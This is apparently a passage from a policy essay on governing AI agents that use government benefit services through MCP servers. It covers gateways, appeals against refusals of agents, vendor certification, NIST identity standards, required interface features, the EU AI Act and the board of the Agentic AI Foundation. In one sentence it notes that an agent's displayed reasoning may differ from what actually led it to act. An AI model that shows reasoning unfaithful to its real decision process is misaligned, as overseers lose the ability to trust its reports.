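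They also distinguish logging from real-time monitoring, which can flag or stop a call without keeping a record of it. A gateway could use this to enforce a rate limit, but agencies would have trouble investigating an attack afterwards, so they would still need logs for calls that change something. An independent auditor should check who has opened those logs, since a statutory limit offers little protection if officials can break it unnoticed.

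### Politically motivated refusals

An official with the power to stop faulty agents could also use it against agents that are merely inconvenient. Suppose a tenants' union makes an app that helps its members appeal against benefit decisions, and the number of appeals doubles. Rather than ban the app, a minister who wants fewer appeals could have the agency cut the app's limit to ten calls an hour and blame server load.

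Private owners also refuse people for bad reasons, but their customers can often go to a competitor. The union's members can't take their appeals to a different benefits agency. The law should therefore list the permitted grounds for refusal, as European rules do for banks, and let users quickly challenge a refusal before a body outside the ministry. That body would need the power to restore access before the deadline for a benefits appeal passed.

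A right of appeal works less well against an unannounced slowdown, because each union member sees only a delay. An independent auditor could compare the limits and refusal rates of all the apps and ask why the union's app was treated worse. The auditor should report to parliament or the courts, not to the minister.

For security, the agency might send the agent only a short refusal code, but it should show the full reason to the user after she logs in. If it had to keep some details secret, the appeal body could still see them.

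### Exclusion of vendors and users

If useful tools accept only certified vendors, people have to choose among those vendors. Chan and colleagues warn that the approved companies might log too much or serve speakers of smaller languages badly. Certification could also strengthen the largest companies, which can most easily afford the tests. Access can be restricted without state ownership too. In *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, Boulos (2025) argues that platforms already block agents arbitrarily and that this threatens liberty as well as consumer choice.

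Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the harm. An independent body could issue agent identifiers automatically and for free, as the non-profit Let's Encrypt does with website security certificates. Owners could require identifiers only for high-risk tools. A law could also make safeguards a factor in liability for harm, instead of requiring tools to refuse every agent without them.

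For a benefits agency, the most important safeguards would be published admission criteria and a right of appeal for both vendors and users. The agency could let any caller request general information but require an identifier for `change_address`. It would also have to keep its website and phone line open for people whose agents it rejects. Ilves and colleagues ask whether governments should provide a basic agent for people who can't afford a good one.

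### Alternatives to ownership

A government can shape agents through standards, rules for vendors or its own purchases. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which asks how organisations should identify agents, authenticate them and revoke their keys. It also asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a single task. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST's project would adapt existing standards such as OAuth and trace an agent's actions back to the person who delegated them.

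The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for a November 2026 conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). With a common standard, the benefits agency wouldn't have to invent its own form of identification, and vendors could build one system for many governments. But a standard can't block calls by itself, so someone still has to run a server that checks the identifier and rejects the agents that fail.

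Protocolized's *A Government Guide to Open Protocols* presents open protocols as an alternative to both depending on a large vendor and building everything in-house. Open protocols make it easier to replace a supplier, but they don't determine who runs the server, since a ministry and a private contractor can both use MCP.

Rules for user interfaces would cover something that the owner of a server can't control. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and identified six features that a law could require:

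- a visible record of the agent's plans and actions
- controls for interrupting the agent or taking over from it
- a mode in which the user must watch sensitive tasks
- rules that users can set, including when the agent needs approval
- a memory that users can inspect and edit
- a display showing whether the agent is confined to a sandbox and whether the sandbox is working

Companies already have reason to offer some of these features, because they make a product easier to use. Feng and colleagues still want regulation, since a company might remove a feature for convenience or after a test showed that customers preferred a version without it. They would start with the features that companies have least reason to provide, such as the report on the sandbox. An interface rule could require the woman's app to show her the claim number before it sends a change, but it couldn't make her read the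 number, and the agency would still need its ownership check. The displayed reasoning may also differ from what led the model to act.

The EU's AI Act puts duties directly on vendors, which has an important advantage over control through a server because these duties can apply wherever a vendor's agent acts, including on a public web form. But Gardhouse and colleagues show that the Act fits agents badly. Most of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and an agent doesn't necessarily count as one. A system can qualify if its maker intends it for a listed use, such as the administration of justice, but a general assistant that someone uses for a benefits form might not.

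The EU has also delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and a voluntary code covers misuse and cybersecurity in some detail. Even when all the duties apply, regulators will check companies only from time to time. They could punish a vendor whose agent changed the mother's address but wouldn't be there to stop the call.

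Procurement terms give a government more detailed control, but only over agents that it buys, not over an app that a claimant chooses for herself. A contract could require notice before the vendor changes the model, access to its logs and the right to move to another supplier. Ilves and colleagues would go further and pay vendors for results, such as processing each building permit within five days with at least 97% accuracy. At 97%, 300 of every 10,000 permits would be wrong, so the contract would also have to specify who finds those errors, who pays for them and which mistakes are too serious to average with the rest.

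### Who governs MCP

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. Anthropic gave MCP to the new foundation, and the other founding contributors were OpenAI and the payments company Block (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The foundation has eight top-tier "Platinum" members: Anthropic, Block, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. The Social Science Research Council reports that each paid $350,000 and that the foundation no longer offers this tier.

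Platinum members get seats on the governing board and "full voting rights on key governance and policy decisions", according to the technology news site The Stack. Gold members pay $200,000 and can nominate someone for a shared seat. By February 2026, the foundation had 146 members. David Nalley of Amazon Web Services, who became chair of the board that month, describes the foundation's structure in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). Each Platinum member has one representative on a technical committee that reviews new projects, and anyone can watch the committee's meetings. Members of every tier can join the seven working groups, including one on "governance, risk and regulatory alignment", and Platinum and Gold members chair them.

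Nalley names only companies as members and mentions no seat for governments. The board sets the foundation's direction, while MCP's own maintainers and working groups decide on changes to the protocol. A government's engineers can propose a change, but they have no vote on the board.

Governments still have some influence. The NSA can publish security advice, NIST can develop identity standards that MCP's maintainers may want to adopt, and a large public buyer can refuse products that lack a feature. A legislature can regulate the apps without changing the protocol. The Inter-American Development Bank's *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026) urges governments in Latin America and the Caribbean to help shape the standards now. Those governments would probably have more influence together than if each asked for its own version of an identity field.

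New America proposes that US agencies treat MCP as infrastructure. The agencies would set security standards, forbid discrimination against outside services and create a registry or a standards body. This would give the state more say over how companies use MCP without owning the protocol. If a single government took over MCP, vendors might adopt another protocol.

### What vendors keep

Controlling a standard may matter less than controlling the popular products that use it. The Social Science Research Council compares MCP to Android, whose basic software is open source. Phone makers that wanted Google's app store or maps had to preinstall Google's other apps. In 2018 the EU ruled that much of this was illegal and fined Google €4.34 billion. The makers of AI apps could gain similar power over MCP by adding features that work only in their own products. So far, they have tended to share new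 features. After OpenAI developed its own way for tools to show forms and charts inside a chat, it worked with Anthropic to turn the idea into an official MCP extension.

Under most ways of dividing control over tools, the vendor would keep the same decisions, including the choice of "connectors", an app's links to particular servers.

| Arrangement | Who can refuse a call at the tool | Who chooses the app's connectors | Who writes the confirmation prompt |
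|---|---|---|---|
| The agency owns the server | Agency | Vendor and user | Vendor |
| A state gateway stands in front of it | Gateway operator and agency | Vendor and user | Vendor |
| The law requires a private owner to offer a server | Private owner | Vendor and user | Vendor |
| The law puts duties on vendors | Tool owner | Vendor and user, within the law | Vendor, within the law |
| The law sets rules for interfaces | Tool owner | Vendor and user | Vendor, to a legal minimum |
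| The agency buys an app for its staff | Tool owner | Agency, if the contract allows it | Vendor, to the agency's specification |

Even in the last case, the vendor writes and updates the client unless the government builds its own, as the UK's trade department did with DBT Assist. A government could also offer the public an app, but people could keep using the ones they have. New America points out that an assistant becomes harder to leave as it collects more information about its user. The woman may prefer an app that already has details about her family and work to a government app that has only her claim.

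The choice of connectors affects whether agents use a public server. A vendor can leave the benefits agency out of its directory, make the connector hard to find, or build in its own tool that does part of the same job. The Social Science Research Council notes that OpenAI's own search tool can run beside the agent on OpenAI's servers, while a call to an outside MCP server requires a round trip. If the woman asks how moving would affect her benefit, her app might therefore search the web and find last year's rates instead of calling `view_claim`. The agency couldn't correct the answer because it would never receive a call.

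The vendor also controls the confirmation prompt. It decides whether users confirm each change or only once a month, which button stands out, and whether the prompt shows the full claim number or just "Update your details?". Chan warns that default spending limits could similarly be too high, because a company's interests may differ from its users'. Users could confirm on the agency's own website instead, but this is practical only for important changes.

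A law could require large apps to offer the official server and to show a clear prompt before any change to a public record. The vendor would still train the model that chooses between the server and a web search, and write the instructions for making that choice.
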